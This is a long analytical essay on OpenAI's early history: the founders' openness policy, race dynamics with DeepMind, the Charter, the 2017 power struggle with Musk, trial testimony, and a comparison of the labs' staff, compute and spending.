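A reader who thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely can reject the fifth step and the urgency that depends on it. The fourth step is an objection only to publishing dangerous research, so it would not apply to a second laboratory that kept its discoveries secret.

### Sutskever's answer and its costs

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research chief, Sutskever, proposed to his colleagues that it become less open as AGI came closer. If OpenAI stopped publishing in time, a careless team would have nothing dangerous to copy. He added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, for "recruitment purposes". Academic researchers build their careers on publications, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire people who would refuse a better-paid job doing secret work.

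Eight years later, when Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's answer in its public reply and claimed that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's "Yup", sent within minutes, shows that he heard the plan early and raised no objection, though it doesn't prove that he had thought the matter through.

For the answer to work as a safety policy, OpenAI would have to notice that a discovery was dangerous before publishing it, and a sudden takeoff would give little warning. According to OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk seven weeks later that the field still lacked "key ideas" for AGI. Researchers who don't know which ideas are missing can publish one of them without realising it.

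The answer also made OpenAI look more like DeepMind. The name "Freemind" had suggested that everyone would have the technology, but Sutskever promised them only its benefits. De Freitas's scientists, who wanted to work out intelligence and do good with it, could have promised the same. If both laboratories intend to keep their methods private and share the benefits, the public has to choose between them based on who controls each one and whether anyone can hold it to its promise.

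While OpenAI was publishing its research, DeepMind made use of it. On 20 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk an update saying that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to produce its "parkour" results, in which simulated bodies learned to get past obstacles. Sutskever evidently took this as a compliment, since the update, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, lists it alongside OpenAI's own successes with a robot hand and a video game. It was also a small example of the copying that Karpathy warned about six months later.

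### How a second contender uses up time

Even a secretive OpenAI would have been a competitor, and some critics thought competition itself was the danger. The forum essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* starts from the possibility that an AI could pass a threshold beyond which it improves itself faster than people can follow. The first team to reach that threshold would get one attempt at safety. Making an AI capable is probably easier than giving it the right values, so a team in a hurry is likely to build a capable AI with the wrong values.

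The essay then describes how two well-meaning teams can push each other into hurrying. One team fears that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety work in order to finish first. The other team sees this and, because it has more reason to trust itself than a competitor, rushes out an AI that it believes is probably safe but hasn't finished checking. This can happen without recklessness or greed, as long as each team trusts itself more than the other, and the founders' letters about Hassabis show that OpenAI did. The writer adds that DeepMind had a comfortable lead over everyone else before OpenAI existed, and a team with such a lead has time to stop and test.

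Anyone who wanted to found OpenAI for the founders' reasons needed to judge how bad a monopoly would be and how much danger a race would add. In an invented example, DeepMind working alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AGI and killing everyone, and a 50 per cent chance of giving Google a monopoly. A rival cuts the chance of a monopoly to 20 per cent but raises the chance of extinction to 15 per cent. If a monopoly is one tenth as bad as extinction, the 30-point fall in the chance of a monopoly only makes up for 3 points of extinction risk, and the rival has added 5, so it makes things worse. If a monopoly is one fifth as bad, the same fall makes up for 6 points, and the rival does slightly more good than harm. The founders wrote a great deal about how bad a monopoly would be. They also estimated DeepMind's chances of success, but their published letters contain no estimate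 of how much danger a race would add.

The letters do contain evidence of hurry. In his February 2016 letter estimating DeepMind's chances, Musk wanted to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, including to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He may have had a safety reason, since a team with a large lead can slow down and still stay ahead. But if DeepMind had reasoned the same way, each laboratory would have been trying to get far enough ahead of the other to be careful, and they couldn't both succeed.

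The same objection would have counted against founding DeepMind if OpenAI had come first, so it doesn't depend on DeepMind being the better laboratory. It does assume that the leader would use its spare time for safety, and the founders had a reasonable reply to that. Musk testified that he was moved to start OpenAI by a conversation in which, by his account, Larry Page was unconcerned that AI might wipe out humanity. If Page made the final decisions at Google, a comfortable lead might have led to very little extra testing. Hassabis's letter is some evidence on the other side, since it shows that he took the danger seriously enough to argue about it with a competitor, though it doesn't show how he would have behaved with AGI almost finished and his employer waiting for it.

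The founders could also say that OpenAI added both a competitor and safety researchers to the field. But many of those researchers might have found work at DeepMind and done their research there without starting a race. The founders' best response is that employees can't restrain the company that pays them. That is a fair reason not to rely on DeepMind's safety team, but it applies to OpenAI's too.

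Competition also made it harder for the two sides to talk, and laboratories cannot agree to slow down together if their leaders are not talking. According to PC Gamer, Musk said in pre-trial testimony in September 2025 that hiring people away from DeepMind had led to a falling-out.

### "Better red than dead" and the promise to stop

Brockman saw the danger of a race. In a letter of 31 January 2018, he wrote that OpenAI must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and he wanted it to "communicate" its "better red than dead" outlook. Communicating it matters because OpenAI's willingness to give way before things become reckless can slow DeepMind down only if DeepMind knows about it and believes it. DeepMind would then have less reason to cut corners.

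The rest of Brockman's letter would not have reassured a competitor. He wanted the staff to grow from 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, and he believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That belief made expansion look responsible, because if he was right, slowing OpenAI down would delay the only group on course to solve the problem. He gave no reasons for the belief in the part of the letter that OpenAI has published, and the passage after his hiring plan is redacted.

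OpenAI made a public commitment that spring in its Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and Musk, who had left the board by then, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The draft defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work", which is narrower than the usual sense because it excludes work without economic value. Under the draft, OpenAI would also fulfil its mission if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI, whereas in his first note of 2015 Altman had wanted anyone but Google to build it first.

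The Charter's central promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. "Value-aligned" means roughly that the project shares OpenAI's aims. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. In March 2019 OpenAI went a little further in the draft announcement of its capped-profit company, which *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces. It said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors then received nothing.

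This is a much stronger reply to the critics than Brockman's slogan. A company that keeps the promise gives up its own chance of building AGI to make the world safer, and it has said publicly in advance that it will. But the promise takes effect late. If safety research needs ten years, a truce in the last two can't make up for the eight years the laboratories spent hurrying. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its competitor was safe and well-intentioned enough to deserve help, and it would do so when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

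DeepMind was the obvious candidate for that help in 2018, since the founders thought Google was far ahead. But seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they too feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. If they still believed this, DeepMind was not value-aligned, and the promise did not cover the lab most likely to build AGI first. If they had come to think DeepMind was value-aligned, they had given up much of their original reason for competing with it.

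OpenAI could have reconciled the two positions by offering DeepMind its researchers and computers in return for outside limits on who controlled the AGI. Sutskever and Brockman objected to anyone having unchecked power, so such limits would have met their objection whatever they thought of Hassabis. The Charter left the details of OpenAI's help to individual agreements, which gave it room for such a deal. But the Charter doesn't make shared control a condition of help, and a laboratory about to win might have seen little need to bargain.

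Musk's views are harder to reconcile with the promise he had called fine. On 26 December 2018 he wrote to the others that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in Hassabis's hands. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have had reason to join DeepMind's effort if DeepMind was close to AGI and careful about safety. Musk instead told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Musk's farewell to the staff

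In May 2026, Brockman told the jury that when Musk announced his departure in February 2018, Musk told OpenAI's staff he would develop AI inside Tesla without regard for safety. Brockman recalled him arguing that there was no purpose if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not", according to the agency report in NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him*.

Musk's remark about sheep can be read more mildly than the claim that introduces it. He may have meant that careful laboratories can't make AI safe if careless ones build it first, because the winner will ignore their rules. Someone who cares about safety can believe that, but it is still the reasoning that *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* warns about, in which each team uses its distrust of the other as an excuse to hurry. Three weeks earlier, in his "better red than dead" letter, Brockman had drawn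 the opposite conclusion from the same danger.

Musk testified in late April, before Brockman. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety and OpenAI as consumed by profit. Altman, who testified after Brockman, argued that only a for-profit company could raise the money for AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both men described the growth of their own laboratories as a way to protect the public.

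Brockman was recalling a speech from eight years earlier, and he acknowledged in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth 30 billion dollars. In December 2024, OpenAI had published its own account of the farewell meeting in a post written to discredit Musk. The account says Musk encouraged the staff to pursue their plan to raise billions of dollars a year and told them he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. It doesn't mention safety, sheep or wolves. The post was about money and control, which may explain the omission, but OpenAI had a strong reason to include such a damaging remark if anyone there remembered it.

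## The objection that the fear served a bid for control

In June 2015 Altman proposed that he, Musk and three others have the final say over how the first AGI was used. He picked the five himself and didn't say how anyone could replace them. A cynic can read the founders' whole correspondence as showing that they didn't much mind a few people holding great power through AI if they were those people, and that fear of Google gave them a respectable reason to want it.

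The plan did contain some restraints. Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. He also wanted researchers' financial rewards to be independent of what they built, which would remove some of their conflicts of interest. By November, in another letter in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he was proposing a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. This gave the head of research a seat, contrary to Altman's earlier view, and let the three insiders outvote the two outsiders. Musk objected to the link with Y Combinator and to how staff would be paid, but not to who held the seats.

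Founders of small charities usually fill the board with themselves and people they trust, and in 2015 OpenAI had nothing to control. The objection is much stronger for 2017, when the founders negotiated over a company they believed might build AGI.

### Bargaining over the new company

Four of OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company because it could raise far more money than a charity. The first proposal, in August 2017, was to divide the shares equally among the four. Musk turned it down, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial.

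Late that month, Brockman and Sutskever discussed their doubts with Zilis, who sent Musk a summary on the 28th. They wanted to know whether he required absolute control or would let everyone else overrule him if they all disagreed with him. Zilis described only one of their conditions as non-negotiable, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to them.

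Zilis thought that for those first years they would accept Musk having nearly full control if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. They feared that he would otherwise make decisions without having the time to understand them. They also wanted more shares for employees, and Zilis thought they would settle for personal stakes somewhat above a tenth of Musk's.

Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company. He didn't say which of their points annoyed him.

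The talks resumed within days. On 4 September, Zilis and Brockman texted about a proposal to guarantee Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. One of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the equity. The archive attributes that text to Brockman and OpenAI attributes it to Zilis, but either way it is a second-hand report of what Musk wanted. Brockman later testified that Musk had demanded a majority stake and "unilateral control", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026). He also said Musk wanted the equity to pay for a city on Mars, which would cost 80 billion dollars.

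In the same exchange, Zilis asked what power the shares would carry if the board made all the decisions. The reply was that the open question was when, if ever, the company would change to a "traditional board". Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, so someone with more than half of the voting shares can usually choose the board. Changing to a traditional board could therefore have strengthened Musk's control.

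Musk still wanted the company to have a public purpose. In notes of a September call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he describes the new company as "essentially" philanthropic and thinks it "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground". On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. That legal form limits a company's aims but doesn't prevent one person from running it.

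### Seats and votes

Musk had described the board he wanted in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. First-round investors, with Musk holding a "supermajority", would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three more, to seats that would in practice belong to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Later investors, allies and independent directors would bring the board to about twelve members, or sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

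| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four | Share held by all seven founders' seats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

Musk pointed to the board of sixteen, where his four seats would give him 25 per cent of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". The original group would hold seven seats, or about 44 per cent, and he added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose. A majority is nine votes, so Musk could win with the support of five of the other twelve directors, and overruling him would take nine of them. He would have had great influence, but he couldn't have ruled alone. The board would have been more than three times as large as either of the two that Altman had proposed in 2015.

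The other founders had more reason to worry about the board of seven. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to "change quickly". With four seats against three, he could win every vote until an eighth director joined and block any proposal until a ninth did. Under the earlier idea of three seats, a disagreement with the other three founders would have ended in a tie. He didn't expect to fill all four seats immediately, but he had the right to, so he could take the majority whenever he needed it.

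Musk's share of the board would have fallen to 25 per cent only if the board grew, and he could have stopped it growing. Under his proposal, a new director could join only if all the existing directors but one agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out, and Musk's side would have had four of the seven seats. The other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but that would have kept the board at seven, with Musk in control. The same rule applied to removing directors, so they couldn't have voted out his appointees either.

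Musk may not have noticed this. He wrote that he was "super tired", and he may have meant the rule to keep unsuitable people off the board. He added that, in his experience, a single vote hardly ever decides the outcome on a board of sensible people. But limits on control are most needed when the person in control no longer wants to give it up, and these would have worked only if Musk still wanted them to.

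### The letter of 20 September

A week later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had been about to commit the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several important concerns because they feared damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They told Musk that they still wanted to work with him and would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable", to do so. But they said the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. They concluded that when AGI came near he would keep his control, whatever he intended at the time.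 They also disagreed with Musk's argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual.

They then reminded Musk that OpenAI was founded "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that avoided that possibility.

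Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* correctly attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to Sutskever and Brockman, who used it to describe what worried Musk, rather than to Musk himself. Their description was probably fair, since Musk didn't dispute it in his replies and it fits what he had written about DeepMind's "one mind".

Sutskever and Brockman's inference about Musk can be challenged. A man with no wish to rule the world may still insist on running a company because he is paying for it, or because an earlier venture went badly when he wasn't in charge. By OpenAI's own account, Musk gave them a similar reason, saying he had been "burned" by lacking full control in the past. But if the structure allowed a dictatorship and another didn't, they had a good reason to prefer the other one even if Musk was likely to keep his word.

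They raised two smaller points with him. They expected that if OpenAI decided to buy the chip company Cerebras, the purchase would go through Tesla, which had a duty to its shareholders and not to OpenAI's mission. They also thought the nonprofit had succeeded because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and they admitted they were much worse at this.

The part addressed to Altman is shorter but about as harsh. They praised his answers to problems they couldn't solve, but said they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function". In machine learning, this is the quantity that training is meant to minimise, and here they meant what Altman was really trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and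 how it connected to his political goals. Musk and Altman had both wanted to be chief executive, so Altman's resistance to Musk's terms could have come from principle, ambition or both.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing Musk about control because they thought their equity was "good enough". Altman "stood his ground" on who would control AGI in the long term, while they had been ready to ignore the question. This admission is some of the best evidence for the cynical reading, because it shows that two people who believed one man's control of AGI could be a catastrophe had nearly agreed to it, partly for money.

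### Musk's reply and the return to the nonprofit

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Within the hour he added that he wasn't telling them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

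Musk didn't respond to the argument about dictatorship. His anger is understandable, since he had provided most of the money and had just learned that his partners had been hiding their doubts. But in August they had asked him for a guarantee that his control would end. If he really meant to give it up, he would have lost little by offering the guarantee, and this was an obvious moment to do so.

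Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He does not answer the questions about his motives in the published letters. On 22 September Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Altman told her that their messages had been inconsistent and sometimes childish, and he took ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

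The nonprofit had a board but no shares to divide. OpenAI's 2026 post claims that in early October Zilis relayed new terms from Musk. Brockman and Sutskever were to show their commitment by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and signing an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. According to the post, the two men never agreed to this. The post includes no document recording the terms.

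### Brockman's journal and the "Kings of AI"

Brockman kept a private journal during the negotiations. Musk's lawyers obtained it through the lawsuit, and passages became public in January 2026 along with Brockman's sworn testimony about it (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*). The journal is valuable evidence of motive because Brockman wasn't writing it to persuade a donor or recruit a researcher. But it has to be read carefully, because he also used it to try out ideas and record what other people told him.

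The line that helped Musk most was "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Brockman wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and what would take him personally "to $1B". A Fortune article from the start of the trial (2026) dates the entry to September 2017 and reports that he thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* dates it to August and describes it as an unsigned document that seems to be Brockman's. On either date, within weeks of signing a letter about dictatorship, he was thinking about his own wealth and about escaping from Musk.

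But Brockman also raised the question of dictatorship in private. In a journal passage quoted by Big Technology, he asked whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", then listed points in Musk's favour, including his fame, resources and sense of what to work on. He had no reason to invent the worry in a journal, so it wasn't merely an argument for bargaining with Musk.

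The entries from November 2017, which OpenAI printed at greater length than Musk's lawyers had, are just as mixed. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote, and noted that OpenAI had a "great position of power" that could disappear quickly. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out. OpenAI says they considered removing him from the board that month and decided against it.

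The same notes record a doubt about Musk's own sincerity. After a conversation with Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk wasn't going to put his personal money at risk or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question is a good one, although Musk had already paid for much of OpenAI. In Brockman's notes of a meeting with him, Musk complains that he hadn't expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash.

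"Being the Kings of AI is not so bad," someone wrote in an undated note among the January documents. The writer is answering a person who thought they should have been more willing to give "it" to Musk, and replies that Musk has now given it to them and that "I want it." PC Gamer credits the note to Altman and guesses that it dates from around 2018, but doesn't explain why it thinks he wrote it. Brockman is also a plausible author, because OpenAI identifies the journal extracts in Musk's January filing as his, though its post doesn't mention the "Kings of AI" passage. The writer evidently liked the idea of power, but the note shouldn't count against Altman unless the exhibit shows that he wrote it.

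### Each side's account at trial

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told jurors in his opening statement that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes", according to Fortune (2026). Brockman's testimony about shares and control supported this account. Altman testified that he had been uncomfortable when Musk suggested that control of OpenAI might "pass to my children", according to a later Fortune report (2026). OpenAI had already told a similar story, about who would succeed Musk, in its January post.

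If Musk meant the remark about his children seriously, it is hard to reconcile with his promise that his control would change quickly. But both accounts of it come from his opponents. Sutskever and Brockman didn't mention his children in their letter of 20 September, though they raised concerns as minor as who would buy a chip company. Musk may have said it casually, and it may have seemed more important once the two sides were in court.

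Musk told the jury that he and Altman had planned to keep AI away "from the bad guys". His lawyer Steven Molo tried to show that the danger to OpenAI's mission had come from Altman and Brockman. Local News Matters reports that Molo used Brockman's journal to suggest that the two were looking for a way out of the nonprofit while assuring Musk that they were committed to it. Brockman said the line about a billion dollars was part of trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Molo asked him why he hadn't donated the other 29 billion dollars of his stake.

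OpenAI answered that Brockman and Sutskever had never accepted Musk's terms for staying with the nonprofit, and had told him and his staff that they preferred a for-profit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't have to choose between these accounts. They are largely compatible, since Musk could have wanted control of the company while Brockman wanted to get rich and be free of Musk.

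### Wanting power and fearing a rival's

None of this shows that the founders were pretending to fear Google. People who compete for power often sincerely fear what their rivals would do with it, and that fear can even produce the ambition. Someone who expects AGI to decide the future, and who trusts his own judgement above everyone else's, will want to be in charge when it arrives. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decision when it wasn't obvious to others. Musk could have sincerely feared DeepMind and still have been a dangerous person to put in sole control of AGI.

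Sutskever and Brockman have a better defence, because they judged Musk, who was on their own side, by the standard they had used for Hassabis, even though they risked losing their largest donor. A critic can answer that refusing Musk's terms also protected their freedom and perhaps their fortunes, and Brockman's journal shows that he had thought of this. But the condition they gave Zilis in August was that power over the company be spread out whatever happened to them, which would have limited any later chief executive, including Altman, as well as Musk.

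The weakness in their defence is that they never described the company they wanted instead. In September they told Musk that "some other structure" could avoid a dictatorship, but did not say what it was. In November Brockman's first choice was a for-profit with an "appropriate control structure", which he also did not define. Agreeing that nobody should have absolute control is much easier than writing rules that bind the people who agree, and in the published letters only Musk tried to write such rules in any detail.

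The cynical reading therefore fits Musk best and Sutskever and Brockman least. Altman is the hardest to judge. He opposed one man's long-term control of AGI when his colleagues were ready to drop the matter, but he also wanted to be chief executive and did not answer their questions about this.

The quarrel is also evidence for part of what the founders feared. They had started a charity so that no single company or person would control AGI, and within two years they were fighting over who would control the company that might build it. If people who had thought hard about that danger fought for control, Google's managers might well do the same.

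Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have put it inside a company he already ran. He argued that nothing else could raise enough money to compete with Google. Whether this was a reason or an excuse depends on how large Google's lead was.

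## How far ahead Google was in people, compute and money

The founders gave many figures for Google's lead, and outsiders can now check some of them against tax filings and company accounts. Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, but its lead in researchers and published work was smaller than the founders told one another. Its computing power became a strong argument only in 2017, well after they had started OpenAI.

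### Researchers and their pay

When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to his whole team, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had offered its first researchers $175,000. The day after the launch, it gave each of them another $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers, as Brockman recalled in a 21 February 2016 letter to Musk, printed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

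None of the letters there gives the size of a DeepMind counteroffer. But Brockman did list what large companies were paying or offering to people OpenAI had hired or wanted to hire:

| Researcher | Company | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | about $1.25 million (a spoken offer) |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
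| Unnamed candidates | Apple | $550,000 in cash |
| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining |

(Brockman gave only the first names of Zaremba and Schulman, but he can hardly have meant anyone else.)

Facebook made the highest offers. DeepMind's was the lowest, below what OpenAI paid its founding team. Yet Musk, replying to the letter that reported these offers, wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it bid higher. He may have been thinking of the people DeepMind already had, whose talent he went on to mention. They included Alex Graves, one of the two scientists Brockman most wanted, whom Brockman had written off as a "DeepMind loyalist". A single offer to one newcomer is also weak evidence of what DeepMind would have paid to keep its own staff.

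OpenAI could match Google's pay for a few people. In 2016 it paid Goodfellow $808,243, slightly more than his package at Google, and Sutskever $1.9 million, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Their pay came to nearly a quarter of the $11.2 million that OpenAI spent that year, so it couldn't have paid dozens of researchers that much. By January 2018 Goodfellow was back at Google. Brockman admitted to Musk that OpenAI was losing people, but "pretty much only" over pay.

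OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, while Hassabis said that year that DeepMind had around 700, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018). That is a ratio of about 13 to 1, not counting Google Brain. But some of DeepMind's staff worked on hospital projects or on cooling Google's data centres. And if Altman was right in 2015 that about fifty people in the field mattered most, comparing total staff exaggerates Google's lead. Brockman claimed to have "the most talent dense team in the field", though he was defending his record to an unhappy donor.

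OpenAI still worried about losing people long after Musk left. PC Gamer reports that in 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon".

### Graphics processors

In July 2017, in the letter that asked Musk for a larger cluster, Sutskever estimated how many GPUs the main laboratories had:

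| Laboratory | GPUs | Multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | about 167 |
| Facebook | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 |
| DeepMind, for its Go program AlphaGo | 5,000, rented from Google Brain | about 8 |
| OpenAI | 600 | 1 |

Apart from OpenAI's own total, these figures are a competitor's guesses. Sutskever had worked at Google Brain until late 2015, so his guesses were probably better than most outsiders', but he didn't explain how he arrived at them, and he was asking for money. He also overstated Brain's lead, writing that it had "an order of magnitude or two more GPUs than anyone" (ten to a hundred times as many), when by his own estimate it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. He had some published evidence that Google was increasing its lead. Earlier that year, he wrote, Google had used about a hundred times the normal amount of computing to design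 a single image classifier automatically.

The ratio of 167 to 1 compares OpenAI with Google Brain, but the founders feared DeepMind most. DeepMind had to share Google's machines, and Sutskever had heard that when Brain ran large networks, it used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. He thought DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work, against about 11 for each member of OpenAI's staff. That advantage was real but modest beside Brain's total. Counting all of Google's machines as DeepMind's assumes that Google's managers would have handed them over, which they might have done if DeepMind had looked close to AGI.

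Sutskever asked Musk for 5,000 GPUs, as many as DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo, its most famous project. He estimated that the increase would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run the machines for a year. Rich donors could therefore have paid for OpenAI to match AlphaGo's hardware.

Matching Brain would have been much harder, though perhaps not as hard as the ratio suggests. Sutskever's price works out at about $2,700 for each additional GPU, so Brain's 100,000 would have cost roughly $270 million. That was less than a third of the billion dollars OpenAI had announced in 2015, so it could have bought them if it had received the full amount. Buildings, power and networking would have added a great deal to the cost. By late August, Sutskever and Brockman thought the data centre they needed would cost $100 million alone.

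Sutskever had not always thought hardware so important. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produced such ideas, and that large clusters played "a less important role". In June 2017 he explained that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but did not make any one of them much faster. A university could therefore still compete with Google, because he attributed 95 per cent of progress to running *big* experiments quickly. Then several groups learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, and the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete became 10 to 100 times larger.

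On Sutskever's account, the founders had little reason to be alarmed by Google's computing power in 2015, but strong reason by mid-2017. A monopoly that looked unlikely when they started OpenAI could have become more likely by then.

### Spending

On 31 January 2018, Musk asked Karpathy for advice. "Working at the cutting edge of AI is unfortunately expensive," Karpathy replied that night. He estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, not including compute, and guessed that its growing team might by then cost half a billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earned about $20 billion in 2016 and could easily afford this.

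The accounts DeepMind had to file in Britain show that Karpathy was roughly right about the total but at least partly wrong about compute. Business Insider reports that DeepMind's expenses for 2016 were £164 million, or about $213 million. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that these included £104.7 million for staff and a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, part of which paid for running and maintaining its computers. But a company can choose what its own units charge each other, so the fee may have been far below what the machines cost Google.

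Expenses are a better guide here than losses, because the published figures for losses disagree. Quartz gives a loss of £123.5 million for 2016, but DeepMind reported £94 million, probably because it subtracted a tax credit.

| Year | DeepMind's expenses | OpenAI's expenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £164 million (about $213 million) | $11.2 million | 19 to 1 |
| 2017 | £334 million (about $433 million) | $28.7 million | 15 to 1 |
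| 2018 | £568 million (about $690 million) | $51.5 million | 13 to 1 |

The figures in pounds come from the accounts DeepMind filed for 2017 and 2018, and the OpenAI column comes from ProPublica. The dollar amounts use the exchange rates in press reports from around the filing dates, including Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2018, so the ratios are approximate. They leave out Google Brain, which would raise them, and the cheap computing OpenAI got from Microsoft, which would lower them.

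OpenAI's spending was growing faster than DeepMind's in percentage terms, but the gap in dollars widened every year, from about $200 million in 2016 to about $640 million in 2018. The dollar gap would have mattered more to anyone who thought, as Karpathy did, that AGI would go to whoever had the most computing power. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", because the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and anyone could copy an improvement from a published paper. He also made a good guess that DeepMind was spending half a billion dollars a year, months before it filed its accounts for 2017.

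The position had been very different in 2015, when DeepMind spent £44.2 million on staff, according to Quartz, or roughly $60 million to $70 million. The $100 million that Musk had thought too small to announce would have paid DeepMind's staff for well over a year. He was comparing OpenAI with everything Google and Facebook spent, and may not have known DeepMind's costs.

OpenAI raised far less than the $1 billion it announced. According to ProPublica's figures, donors gave it $96.9 million from 2016 to 2018, slightly less than the smaller figure Musk had rejected.

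At the end of 2018 the nonprofit's assets exceeded its debts by only $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending. Altman told Musk that December that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, so he must have been counting on money promised by donors or investors. DeepMind's expenses in 2016 came to about 1 per cent of Alphabet's profit. Musk's best reason for pessimism was that Google could easily have doubled DeepMind's budget, while OpenAI had to find new donors just to stay open.

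### A third of all research?

Karpathy also told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research". Earlier the same day he had sent him figures from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which he considered the top conference devoted to deep learning. Google was "dominating" with 83 submitted papers, he wrote, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. He didn't mention the total, which was 935 according to *An early overview of ICLR2018 (part 3)* by the blogger prlz77. Google's share of that was just under 9 per cent. Paper Copilot lists 1,013 papers, apparently because it includes withdrawn ones, which would make Google's share about 8 per cent.

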